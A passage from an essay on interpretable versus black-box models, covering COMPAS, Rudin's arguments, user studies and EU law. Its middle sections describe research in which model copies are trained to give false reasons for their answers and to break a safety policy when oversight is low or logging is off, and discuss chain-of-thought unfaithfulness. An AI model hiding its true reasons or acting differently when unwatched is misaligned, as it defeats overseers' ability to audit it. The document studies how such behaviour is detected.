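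Individual scores are even harder to explain. One Broward defendant with 22 arrests and 40 charges had the lowest possible violence score. Someone may have typed a wrong answer into the form, or the formula may give such a record little weight. If staff mistyped 1% of answers at random, about three quarters of the 137-question forms would have an error. The violence score uses at most 26 of the answers, so up to about 23% of the forms would have an error that could affect it. Without the formula, neither the defendant nor a critic can tell which errors changed the score.

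### Whether every explanation must be wrong

Rudin also has a general argument that would apply even if Equivant published everything. She writes that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. The argument works against a second model that is supposed to stand in for the first. But an explanation can differ from a model either by stating something false or by leaving something out, and only a false statement makes it wrong. Suppose that a risk model $f$ takes a defendant's race and all the other facts $x$, and that someone claims

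$$f(x, \text{black}) = f(x, \text{white}) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The statement that a model ignores race is true of every model that does so, and it can't replace any of them because it doesn't give anyone's score. But if it is true of $f$, it is completely true, and it answers one of the main questions people had about COMPAS.

Omissions can still make an explanation useless. Rudin gives the example of maps that highlight the parts of a picture an image classifier used. For one photograph of a dog, the map for "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps may have accurately shown which parts the network used, but neither showed why it ranked one label above the other. Rudin proposes calling approximations of a black box "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations", so that nobody mistakes them for the whole calculation.

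A partial claim is useful if someone can check it. An examiner could check whether race affects a score by scoring the same record twice and changing only the race. The examiner could check for an indirect effect by changing the answer about how hard it is to find a job that pays above the minimum wage. Outsiders could run neither test on COMPAS, but anyone with access to a language model can run thousands of such paired tests.

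Researchers who have the weights can also test an explanation by switching off a component of the model, or changing its value, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Some explanations have passed such tests. Gao and colleagues predicted, from their account of how a small sparse model counts brackets, that it would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did. When Madsen and colleagues amplified named concepts inside Steerling-8B, the text usually moved towards those concepts. Both models were restricted by design to make them easier to interpret, so these results are weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

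Explanations based on a model's internals can repeat the possible mistake about race in COMPAS if researchers don't test them by intervening on the model. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads some fact from a network's internal numbers. Madsen and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it. If a case file mentions a defendant's race, a probe may well find it inside a model whose decision doesn't depend on it. Madsen and colleagues raise similar objections to sparse autoencoders, whose components can rebuild a network's internal state without being the units the network calculates with. Guide Labs sells an alternative to these methods, but researchers with no product to sell often make the same criticism. Barez and colleagues also urge care in drawing conclusions from information found inside a network,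 and they report a growing demand for claims that other researchers could prove false.

### Asking the model

Many language models also write a chain of thought before they answer, and a reader may take it as an explanation of how the model reached its answer. An experimenter can test whether it is accurate by adding a hint to a question, such as a note that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its chain of thought doesn't mention the note, the explanation has left out something that influenced the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues reported that chains of thought can be unfaithful in this way.

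Nobody knows the true reasons for an ordinary model's decisions, so it is hard to measure how often its stated reasons are right. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by training models to follow known rules. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, to answer yes or no about cases described by ten named fields. In one scenario, the model decided whether to violate a safety policy, given fields that included the level of human oversight, whether logging was on and the estimated risk. The other scenarios were about buying cars and choosing films. Each copy learned its own randomly drawn decision tree, which used between one and four of the fields. These rules were about as short as the CORELS list, but they were hidden inside a large neural network.

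A third of the copies learned only to answer. Another third also learned to give the true reason, such as "yes, because oversight is low and logging is off". The rest learned to give a false reason that named only fields the rule ignored.

GPT-5.1 then served as an automated auditor. It was given ten cases with the copy's answers, sometimes with the output of one explanation method, and proposed a rule that might explain them. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 other cases, and Zhong and colleagues counted how often it predicted the copy's answer. The last column of the table gives an F1 score for the copies without trained reasons. The score is high only if the proposed rule names most of the relevant fields and few irrelevant ones.

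| Evidence besides the ten cases | Accuracy, no reasons trained | Accuracy, true reasons | Accuracy, false reasons | Fields identified (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% | 61.6 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% | 65.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% | 73.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% | 78.4 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% | 63.2 |
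| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2 |

The 90% intervals for accuracy extend about two points either way. The auditor did best in the table when given true stated reasons, scoring almost nine points higher than with no explanation. With false reasons, it did slightly worse than with none and named the decoy fields more often than chance. When a copy had not been trained to give reasons, asking for them helped by only 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. An auditor of a deployed system wouldn't know which of these three situations applied.

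The copies gave their reasons after answering, so these results don't directly measure chain of thought. A model writes its chain of thought before it answers, so the text can affect the answer. But a model can still use information it never writes down, as the test with the professor's note would show.

### Looking inside

Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each field would push the answer towards yes or no. Relevance patching, a related but more refined method, scores how much each field contributed. It improved accuracy by 3.7 to 6.4 points over ten example cases alone, and false stated reasons did not lead it to the decoy fields. With only three example cases, it improved accuracy by about ten points, both for copies without trained reasons and for those that gave false ones. This is the strongest result for looking inside the model, because the method still worked on models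 trained to mislead.

Relevance patching was better at finding the relevant fields than at predicting answers. Its F1 score for finding them was almost 17 points higher than the score with the ten cases alone. To predict an answer, the auditor also needs to know the exact thresholds and how the fields combine.

The other internal methods, including sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, brought no reliable gain. Zhong and colleagues found that, in the car scenario, whether a field belonged to the rule explained more than half of the variation in the relevance patching scores, but at most about 2% for the sparse autoencoder and for the logit lens, which reads word predictions from a network's middle layers. The logit lens scores depended mostly on which field was being examined, whether or not that field affected the decision. An auditor who relied on the logit lens might learn that the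 model had registered "colour" but not whether colour affected the decision.

Zhong and colleagues also show why a study has to control what a model will say about itself. Let $D$ be the observed cases and answers, $V$ the stated reasons, $W$ the output of an internal method, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's answer to it. The most that $W$ can add to the best possible accuracy satisfies

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)},$$

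where $I$ measures how much $W$ reveals about the answer beyond everything else the auditor has. If $I$ is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most ten percentage points. If the model has already stated its true rule, $I$ may be close to zero. A study that never asks the model for its reasons could therefore credit an internal method with information that a simple question would have revealed.

A method that doesn't use the model's internals did about as well as relevance patching for the copies that gave false reasons. It searches for decision trees that fit the ten cases and has them vote on each new case. It reached 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three situations. The method has an unfair advantage because it is built on the correct assumption that the rule is a tree. Still, the comparison suggests that knowing a model's form can help about as much as access to its internals, which supports Rudin's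 preference for restricting the form in advance.

All the methods did badly when a rule depended on four fields. Relevance patching reached 60.8%, and the ten cases alone got 57.2%. Each rule gave its more common answer in 50% to 60% of cases, so always guessing that answer would have done nearly as well. A coding agent spent about 25 hours trying 78 variants to improve on these results. The best beat relevance patching by one or two points, mostly within the margin of error.

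Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed on harder problems. That seems right for long rules, but it's less certain for sparse autoencoders. The team used an existing set of components, apparently made for Gemma before additional training planted the rules. Such a set might have no component for a newly planted rule, yet still describe behaviour that a model learned in its original training. The auditor may also have used some of the methods' outputs poorly, although the signal analysis suggests that the sparse autoencoder's output contained little about the rule. All 720 models are also tiny compared with frontier systems, whose reasons may not correspond to named fields.

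Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests alone can miss a system that deceives its examiners, which is a good reason to look inside the system. But they write that it isn't clear whether current interpretability methods are sufficient for such failures, and they list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks.

### Finding a fault and certifying a decision

An explanation that is often wrong can still be useful for finding faults, because an examiner can check each suspicion. In Pando, gradient-based signals ranked a field that mattered above one that didn't in more than 79% of comparisons, while the sparse autoencoder's signals did no better than chance. If such a signal leads an examiner to suspect that a model breaks its safety policy when logging is off, the examiner can run the same cases with logging on and off. If the behaviour changes, the fault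 is real, however unreliable the signal was. If it doesn't, the check has taken only a few minutes. A suspicious chain of thought can be useful in the same way.

Finding nothing improper in an explanation of a model is much weaker evidence than finding something improper, because a chain of thought may leave out improper reasoning and a method that examines the model's internals may miss it.

Certifying a decision about one person requires that stronger kind of evidence. Suppose a model advises a parole board against releasing a prisoner, and the explanation names an earlier parole violation. The violation may have mattered, but to certify the advice, the board would also need to know that it didn't depend on anything improper, such as the prisoner's race or neighbourhood. The board would also want to know what the model would have advised if the violation had been a clerical error. In Pando,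 the rules inferred with the best internal method were wrong about roughly one new case in five, and those rules used at most four named fields.

Direct experiments can settle some of these questions without any explanation. If the model bases its advice on six yes-or-no facts, the board can run all 64 combinations and put the results in a table. The table would be a perfectly faithful account of how the advice depends on them, so the board could use it instead of the model, as Rudin's argument predicts. If the model reads the prisoner's whole file, the board can remove the violation or change the name and address and see whether the advice changes. Each result would be true for that file and that change, but nobody could try every change that might matter.

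## Does a readable model lead to better decisions, and is that worth some accuracy?

If a readable score predicts arrests as well as a black box does, a court loses no accuracy by choosing the score, even if no judge reads the formula. If the readable model is less accurate, as most of the bird classifiers were, someone has to benefit enough from reading it to make up for the lost accuracy. Users might catch more of its mistakes, developers might repair it, and people affected by its decisions might contest them. Most of the experiments have studied users, with mostly disappointing results.

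### Guessing the price of an apartment

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first, with 1,250 people, some participants had a model with two inputs (number of bathrooms and floor area) and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the model's formula, and the other half saw only its predictions. Another group had no model. The two models gave the same rounded price for nearly every apartment, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

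People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what price the model would give, but they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, participants would on average have done better by copying the model.

The final apartments were chosen so that the formula would misprice them. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms far too high. People who could see the formula, and therefore the reason for the mistake, corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new participants and more typical American prices.

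Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of the readable version disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 participants, except among those who were warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. But even with these aids, people with the readable model only did as well as the others.

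Having people decide before they see an AI's advice seems to help in legal judgments too. In two experiments, *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* found that people who judged before seeing incorrect AI advice were more accurate than people who judged after seeing it. A court could therefore ask judges to record a provisional decision first, whatever kind of model it uses.

Online participants guessing apartment prices are in a very different situation from a probation officer who uses the same five-line score every day. The officer might learn where the score goes wrong, or might stop looking at it.

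### Teachers, property workers and insurance adjusters

Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited people with more relevant backgrounds, 168 from schools and 168 from the property business. The models predicted whether a pupil would fail or a house would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear formula, and one black box, with or without an after-the-fact explanation. For each model, participants predicted its output for one pupil or house and named the input that mattered most.

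The two kinds of model showed no significant difference on either task, and participants found the interpretable ones more confusing. With a decision tree, people often named the input at the top as the most important, whether or not it was. But either kind of model could still have a moderate advantage, because each group gave about 160 answers, which leaves the difference between two success rates uncertain by roughly ten percentage points either way. The people with a black box also got a summary of which inputs mattered most overall, so the model wasn't completely opaque to them.

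The same study shows that the accuracy lost by using an interpretable model can depend a lot on the measure. The best black box and the best interpretable model were within about a percentage point of each other in overall accuracy. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so they care about what share of the houses at the top of the list belong there. The best black box scored 85% on that measure and the best interpretable model 78%, which means about 380 more wasted visits with the interpretable model over some 5,400 inspections. For the pupils, the two tied at 77%. Bell and colleagues did not try an additive model such as the EBM, which might have closed part of the gap on houses.

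*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (2024) found a larger loss of accuracy. Kenny and Shah adapted BERT, a small language model from 2018, to decide who was liable for a car crash from a written statement. Insurers must base these decisions on permitted facts, such as who ran a red light, and not on a driver's nationality. The adapted model compares each sentence with eight permitted concepts and combines the similarity scores using weights. An expert fixes whether each weight is positive or negative. The adapted model was 60.8% accurate, compared with 68.7% for the unrestricted model. On a public set of beer reviews, the figures were 77.4% and 84.2%, for an average loss of 7.3 points across the two tests.

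As with the birds, the models regained some accuracy when their concept names became less reliable. Some versions interpreted each sentence in the context of the whole text, and the best of these reached 66.3% on the crashes and 85.1% on the beers, slightly above the unrestricted model. But their strongest concept matched the human label only about 20% of the time, compared with about 45% in the stricter version.

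Kenny and Shah then asked eight insurance adjusters to classify eight statements each, half of them with the model's help. The adjusters averaged 110 seconds with help and 123 without, and rated their confidence at 6.5 out of 7 with help and 6.4 without. Kenny and Shah conclude that people benefit from the readable model despite its lower accuracy, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The only statistically significant test compares adjusters who became faster with adjusters who became slower, and those two groups would differ even if the changes were due to chance. The adjusters made only one mistake in 64 classifications, and that was with the model's help. Nobody used the more accurate black box, which might have saved as much time.

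### Trials with judges and doctors

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court gave a judge a risk score in a randomly chosen half of bail hearings. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls this the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts, mostly about criminal history. A fixed formula turns that score into a recommendation. The judge either demands cash bail or releases the person on a signature.

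Measuring the judge's mistakes is difficult because nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, solve this with the random assignment. Let $G$ be the share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. The judge releases some of them and wrongly demands bail from the rest, so

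$$G = \text{released and behaved well} + \text{wrongly made to post bail}.$$

The trial randomizes who gets the score, so $G$ is the same on average with and without it. If the first term rises from 60% to 63% of cases, the second must have fallen by three percentage points, even though nobody knows the second term's size. D’Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the method can give only a range for an algorithm that decides alone, because no defendant in the trial had their case decided that way.

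In the 1,891 cases in the interim data, the judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation 69.9% of the time when the judge didn't see it and 75.5% when the judge did, so the score changed some decisions. But it did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Following the score alone would have led to significantly more errors than the judge made on missed court dates and new violent crimes, often by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well. Replacing the judge with a large language model also led to more errors. In this trial, one readable score failed to help one court. No black-box score was tested, so we can't tell whether one would have done better.

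Two medical studies from 2026 found larger gains, but neither shows that readability caused them. In *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine*, nine clinicians predicted which of 205 patients would need a breathing tube again after its removal. When they saw a model's predictions and the factors behind them, their accuracy rose from 59.5% to 73.2% and they took about a quarter as long. They had a lot of room to improve, since 43% of the patients needed the tube again and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The study compared this help only with no help at all, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole gain.

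The other study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), used a black box that cited sources. The accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 answers. Helpful changes outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one, so roughly two dozen correct answers became wrong. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) reports that, in the wider literature, almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice but doesn't necessarily help them tell right advice from wrong.

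### What builders find

One detail in the apartment study favors readable models. Although the visible numbers distracted participants, they helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predict where the model would fail. The researchers saw from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they invented apartments that would produce this error. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

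*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the best-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network did much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. But when another program learned readable rules from the same records, one rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death.

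The rule matched the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and the researchers couldn't tell what else it had learned, so they used logistic regression on patients instead. Caruana's team later fitted an additive model from the same family as the EBM. It showed the same drop in risk for asthma, which a doctor could see and remove, and it was about as accurate as the best black boxes. The nine-point loss from choosing logistic regression in the 1990s was therefore larger than necessary.

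A comparison on a fixed test set doesn't measure this benefit of a readable model. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, so removing the asthma rule lowers the test score. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients died under intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts 5% gets the best test score but underestimates the risk by fifteen percentage points for asthma patients who are sent home because of its prediction.

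Mistakes in the data cause a similar problem. In Rudin's project on New York's electrical grid, correcting the records helped more than any change of algorithm. A benchmark trains and tests every algorithm on records with the same faults, so finding those faults doesn't improve a team's score unless someone measures performance again on the corrected data.

The evidence on builders is persuasive but anecdotal, and it comes mostly from people who favour readable models. We don't hear about teams that read a formula carefully and missed the fault, or teams that found bad records by examining a black box's mistakes. The wrong-paddle Pong tree and the small language model that miscounted brackets are two more cases in which reading a model exposed a fault that researchers could then confirm. A better test would plant faults in a dataset, give half the teams readable models and the other half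 black boxes, and count the faults each group finds.

### When two points are worth losing

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 cases a year. A black box is right in 90% of them and a readable model in 88%, so the readable one makes 200 more mistakes. A person reviews every prediction, catches a share $c$ of the model's $E$ errors, and wrongly overturns a share $w$ of its correct predictions. The final number of errors is

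$$E(1-c) + (10{,}000 - E)\,w.$$

The table uses invented review rates, with $w$ at 1% throughout.

| | Model's errors | Share caught | Errors left | Correct predictions overturned | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 1,000 | 10% | 900 | 90 | 990 |
| Readable model, good review | 1,200 | 30% | 840 | 88 | 928 |
| Readable model, distracted review | 1,200 | 5% | 1,140 | 88 | 1,228 |

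With a good review, the readable model leads to 62 fewer errors than the black box, despite its lower accuracy. If the formula distracts reviewers, as it did in the apartment experiments, the readable model leads to 238 more. Reviewers would have to catch about 25% of the readable model's errors to make up for the two points of lost accuracy, and none of the experiments above found close to the necessary improvement over a black box.

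The break-even point also depends on how hard the task is. If the black box is wrong in 2% of cases and the readable model in 4%, reviewers would have to catch about 55% of the readable model's errors. If the error rates are 33% and 35%, as they might be for rearrests, reviewers would have to catch only about 15%. But chance causes many of the errors in predicting arrests, and no reviewer can catch those. If chance accounts for two thirds of the errors, reviewers would have to catch almost half of the rest.

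If builders repair a fault before release, busy reviewers don't have to catch it. Suppose the black box scores 90% on the test but contains a fault like the asthma rule, which makes it wrong in another 3% of cases once the agency acts on its advice. Its accuracy in use would be 87%, and the readable model with the fault removed would be ahead at 88%, even before anyone reviews a case.

### Is validated accuracy enough?

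The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that a medical system's tested accuracy can matter more than anyone's ability to explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't fully understand lithium, but they rely on both drugs because trials showed that they help. Many treatments with convincing explanations have turned out not to work. If a black box diagnoses more patients correctly in a proper trial, a patient who gets the less accurate readable system gets an explanation but also a higher chance of a wrong diagnosis.

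The user studies strengthen this argument, since an explanation that doesn't help doctors reject bad advice can't replace testing. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues similarly hold that current explanation methods are no substitute for rigorous validation.

The comparison with drugs is weaker than it looks, however, because aspirin acts on the body in much the same way in every hospital, whereas a model's predictions can depend on who orders which tests and who goes to intensive care. *Stop comparing spells* gives the example of systems that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, some of which did noticeably worse when outsiders tested them. Suppose such a system gives a patient who looks stable a 73% risk of sepsis. The doctor should act if the prediction is based on an early change in the patient's pulse, but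 should probably wait if it is based on a habit of the hospital where the training data came from. The doctor can't tell which from the system's overall accuracy, because that figure is the same in both cases.

London could answer that each hospital should run its own tests and repeat them as conditions change. Those tests would catch a general drop in accuracy, and readable models need them too, since they also fail when conditions change. But the tests rely on patient outcomes, which would include deaths among asthma patients sent home, whereas a doctor who reads the rule can object to it before any patient is sent home.

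A prisoner who thinks the board has got his case wrong may accept that a model is right about 88 people in 100 and still want to show that he is one of the other 12. A readable score gives his lawyer specific entries to contest. His interest in answering the case against him is a reason to accept some loss of accuracy, even if too few decisions are contested to make up for that loss. How much loss it justifies is a matter of judgment, and other prisoners are harmed if the less accurate score keeps more of them in prison by mistake.

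### The opaque judge

Human decision-makers are hard to read too. *From Klebsiella and Candida to artificial intelligence* mentions the view that expert clinicians pick up subtle cues without being aware of them and can't fully describe how they reach a decision. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that demanding that every step of an algorithm be readable would hold it to a higher standard than we hold people. When we ask a judge for reasons, we expect to hear about evidence and aims, not a description of the judge's brain activity.

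The Wisconsin trial partly supports this argument. An opaque judge made fewer errors than a readable score on two of the three outcomes, and few people would replace the judge with the score just because the score is readable. If accuracy justifies trusting an opaque judge, it can probably sometimes justify trusting an opaque machine. Researchers can also run paired tests on a machine but not on a judge.

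Judges, though, have to give reasons in public, and a higher court can overturn a decision whose reasons are bad in law. A judge's stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the judge has to defend them and can expect lawyers to cite them in the next similar case. A language model isn't bound by the reasons it gave for earlier decisions.

Another difference is that many judges can follow the same model. If a hundred judges each have their own blind spots, a defendant may be lucky with the next judge, and appeal courts can see from conflicting decisions that something is wrong. If all hundred follow one model, they make the same mistake about every defendant of a certain kind, and there is no disagreement to reveal it. A readable rule used everywhere would also repeat its mistakes, but if the rule is published and a lawyer finds an error in it, that discovery applies to every defendant judged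 by the rule.

Members of the public seem to put more weight on explanations in criminal justice than in medicine. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British citizens' juries, each made up of 18 people who heard from experts and debated for five days. The jurors chose between a fully explained system that was less accurate than human experts, a partly explained one that matched them, and an unexplained one that beat them. For diagnosing strokes, 31 of the 36 jurors chose the unexplained system, and for matching kidneys to patients, 33 did. One juror compared a kidney offer to a lottery win, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. For a criminal justice decision, eight chose the most accurate system, and 15 chose the least accurate one because it was fully explained. The organisers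 had invented the accuracy levels to force a choice, and courts that predict arrests from a table of records may not have to give up any accuracy to get an explanation.

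## What could be required of systems in high-stakes roles?

A legislature has to write a rule that vendors may try to get around, whereas the British jurors only had to pick a system. Rudin proposes two possible rules. The first would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well, and selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. The second, weaker rule would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The organisation could still sell the black box, but buyers would see how much accuracy they gained by giving up an interpretable model.

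Rudin wrote these proposals for predictive models such as risk scores. They have very different effects on a frontier language model depending on whether it scores parole risk from a table, reads prisoners' whole files, or works as an agent with access to sensitive systems.

### A parole score from a table

The first rule clearly applies here, because short rules have matched the accuracy of black boxes on tables of arrest records. A company selling a parole board a language model for this job would have to show that the model beats the best short rule or additive model. It might, since pretrained models have a small lead on tables of credit data, but the board has no reason to assume that it would.

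A regulator would first have to define "equally well". Suppose a language model and a short rule make predictions for the same 1,000 former prisoners and disagree about 200 of them, so that exactly one is right about each of those 200. If the language model is right about 110 and the short rule about 90, the language model is two percentage points more accurate. But two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. With 10,000 people and a split of 1,100 to 900, chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

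The smaller test therefore blocks the sale if the vendor must prove that its black box is better, but allows it if a critic must prove that the short rule is within one point of the black box. Rudin puts the burden of proof on the vendor, but she doesn't set a margin or say which measure of performance counts. The choice of measure can decide the result, as it did for the house inspections that Bell and colleagues studied.

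Rudin also prefers the short rule for a reason unrelated to accuracy. She writes that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and that judges are supposed to take that into account themselves. Many of them may not know this. With a published list of points, a parole board can see what the score leaves out and adjust for it.

### A model that reads the file

A short scoring rule can't take a prisoner's file as input, so the most obvious interpretable alternative is to have a language model extract named facts from the file and combine them in a published score. Nobody seems to have compared this with a language model that reads the file and estimates the risk directly. Without that comparison, nobody can show that an equally accurate interpretable model exists, so the first rule has no practical effect. The vendor also has a good reason not to look for such a model. Rudin's weaker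 rule would have more effect here, because it would force someone to make the comparison.

A useful test would run three systems on the same past releases. In a made-up example, a published score using only the table might be right 67% of the time, a score using facts extracted from the file 70%, and the direct estimate 71%. The file would then add four percentage points of accuracy, and the extracted facts would capture three of them. A regulator who allowed a one-point margin would ban the direct estimate. If the score using extracted facts reached only 68%, the vendor could keep selling the direct estimate, and the board would know that the readable score was three points less accurate.

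Such a test could easily go wrong. Files may contain notes written after the release, and a model that reads them isn't predicting anything. The test would also cover only people whom earlier boards released, because nobody knows what the others would have done.

A direct estimate also makes it harder for the board to use its own knowledge. If a psychologist's report in the file is encouraging, the board can't tell whether the model has already lowered its risk estimate because of it, so the board may count the report twice or not at all.

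### An agent with access to sensitive systems

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to find and repair faults in its computer network. No interpretable agent is known to do this comparably well, so Rudin's first rule would permit any black-box agent, however reckless. A vendor could satisfy the second rule by reporting that the best interpretable program completes few or none of the tasks.

This gap exists because the proposals compare two models and assume that one of them will be used. That makes sense for bail, where a court has to decide about every defendant. A hospital can keep its human technicians instead, so it has to decide whether the agent is safe enough to use at all, and the lack of an interpretable rival doesn't show whether it is.

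Some parts of the agent's work have readable alternatives. For instance, a list of permissions can determine who may open a patient's record, so a language model doesn't need to decide each time. A regulator could apply Rudin's first rule to such decisions, even if it can't apply the rule to the agent as a whole.

### Who builds the rival, and who judges it?

Under the reporting rule, the vendor would build the interpretable model that buyers compare with its own product. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to make vendors do this carefully, but they could still choose a weak method. For instance, a vendor who reported only logistic regression could hide the fact that an additive model does as well as the black box.

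Outsiders could build a stronger competing model if they were given the data, as entrants in FICO's competition were. Parole files are confidential, so a regulator would probably have to let approved teams work on them in a secure facility. Rudin suggests paying the developers of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. The developers would earn no licence fees, but she thinks academics and charitable foundations would find such projects attractive.

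The cost of developing an interpretable rival to a black box varies greatly. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, analysts' time and computing cost less than a flawed model does. Her argument is convincing for a short rule list, but not for a weight-sparse language model, whose computing costs are enormous. A law would therefore have to specify how much the rival's developers may spend. Weight-sparse models will lose on any task that needs a capable language model if their developers get only the black box's own budget, but nobody will pay for the attempt if developers may spend whatever it takes.

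A rule requiring interpretable models would also have to define them. Rudin says that no definition fits every field, and wants a broad one that people can adapt to each. A broad definition makes it easier to find an interpretable model for a serious task, but also easier to fake compliance. For example, a bird classifier that predicts species from named attributes would qualify under a loose definition, even if its "yellow belly" score contains hidden information about the species.

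A test taken by the people who need to read the model would be harder to fake. A regulator could give parole lawyers a set of records, change an entry in each, and ask them to work out the new prediction. They could do this exactly with the CORELS rules, but would sometimes get it wrong with a model whose scores contain hidden information. The regulator should publish the pass mark before any vendor submits a model.

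### Why COMPAS kept its customers

Rudin reports that the evidence of equal accuracy did not slow the justice system's move towards proprietary tools. Her main explanation is that secrecy is profitable. Anyone can copy a rule list that fits on an index card, so no company can make much money from it. Vendors also don't suffer for their scores' errors, though a typing mistake in a complicated form may keep someone in prison for years. Rudin compares the vendors' position to that of the agencies that rated mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

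Rudin gives another example from the California wildfires of 2018, when Google showed air-quality estimates from a company called BreezoMeter. BreezoMeter's proprietary model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. According to Rudin, the US Environmental Protection Agency's free index would have given a reliable result.

One defence of secrecy is that people would game a published score. Rudin answers that people should be able to improve a well-designed score only by becoming a lower risk. The simplest rearrest models leave little to game, because defendants can't change their age or their past arrests. Defendants could lie about whether their friends take drugs, but they could probably guess which answer looks better without seeing the COMPAS formula.

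The profit motive explains why companies don't sell short rules, but not why courts keep paying for secret ones. Courts are probably also buying questionnaires, software, training and technical support, and the defendants who would benefit from a better score have no say in the purchase. This explanation is a guess, but it fits how some public scores have spread. New Jersey has used the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-fact score from the Wisconsin trial, since 2017. A private foundation paid for its development. The US Justice Department introduced PATTERN, a risk score for federal prisoners that uses published points, in 2019, after Congress passed a law requiring such a tool. In both cases, somebody other than a vendor paid for a public score and helped put it into use.

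Rudin also mentioned a California law replacing cash bail with risk assessments. Voters rejected it in November 2020, before it took effect. It is harder to establish whether COMPAS is used less than before, because American states and counties choose their own tools.

### What European law requires

Rudin objected that European law required an explanation but not an interpretable model, and that is still the case. The main provisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and in its AI Act of 2024.

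| Provision | What it requires | Type of duty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on fully automated decisions with serious effects, and in most permitted cases a right to human intervention and to contest the result | Human review |
| AI Act, Article 13 | High-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, with instructions that cover accuracy and limitations | Documentation, and some explanation |
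| AI Act, Article 14 | People who can oversee the system, understand its limits, disregard its output and stop it | Human control |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation, for people whom certain decisions seriously affect, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Explanation |

Rudin complained that nobody knew whether an explanation under the GDPR had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The EU's Court of Justice has since partly answered this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a woman whom a mobile phone company turned down because of an automated credit check. The court relied on a different article of the GDPR, which gives people a right to information about automated decisions. It held that she was entitled to learn which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. An explanation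 that identified the wrong variable as the cause, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done, would presumably fail this test.

But the court also indicated that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Rudin doesn't think this is enough. A bank might truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. But the smallest change that reverses a decision can differ from person to person, and knowing it doesn't help anyone weigh facts the model never considered.

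Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which seems to leave out any score that a person reviews. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, which narrows this gap. Decisions about prisoners mostly come under a separate EU directive on criminal justice, which has a similar rule.

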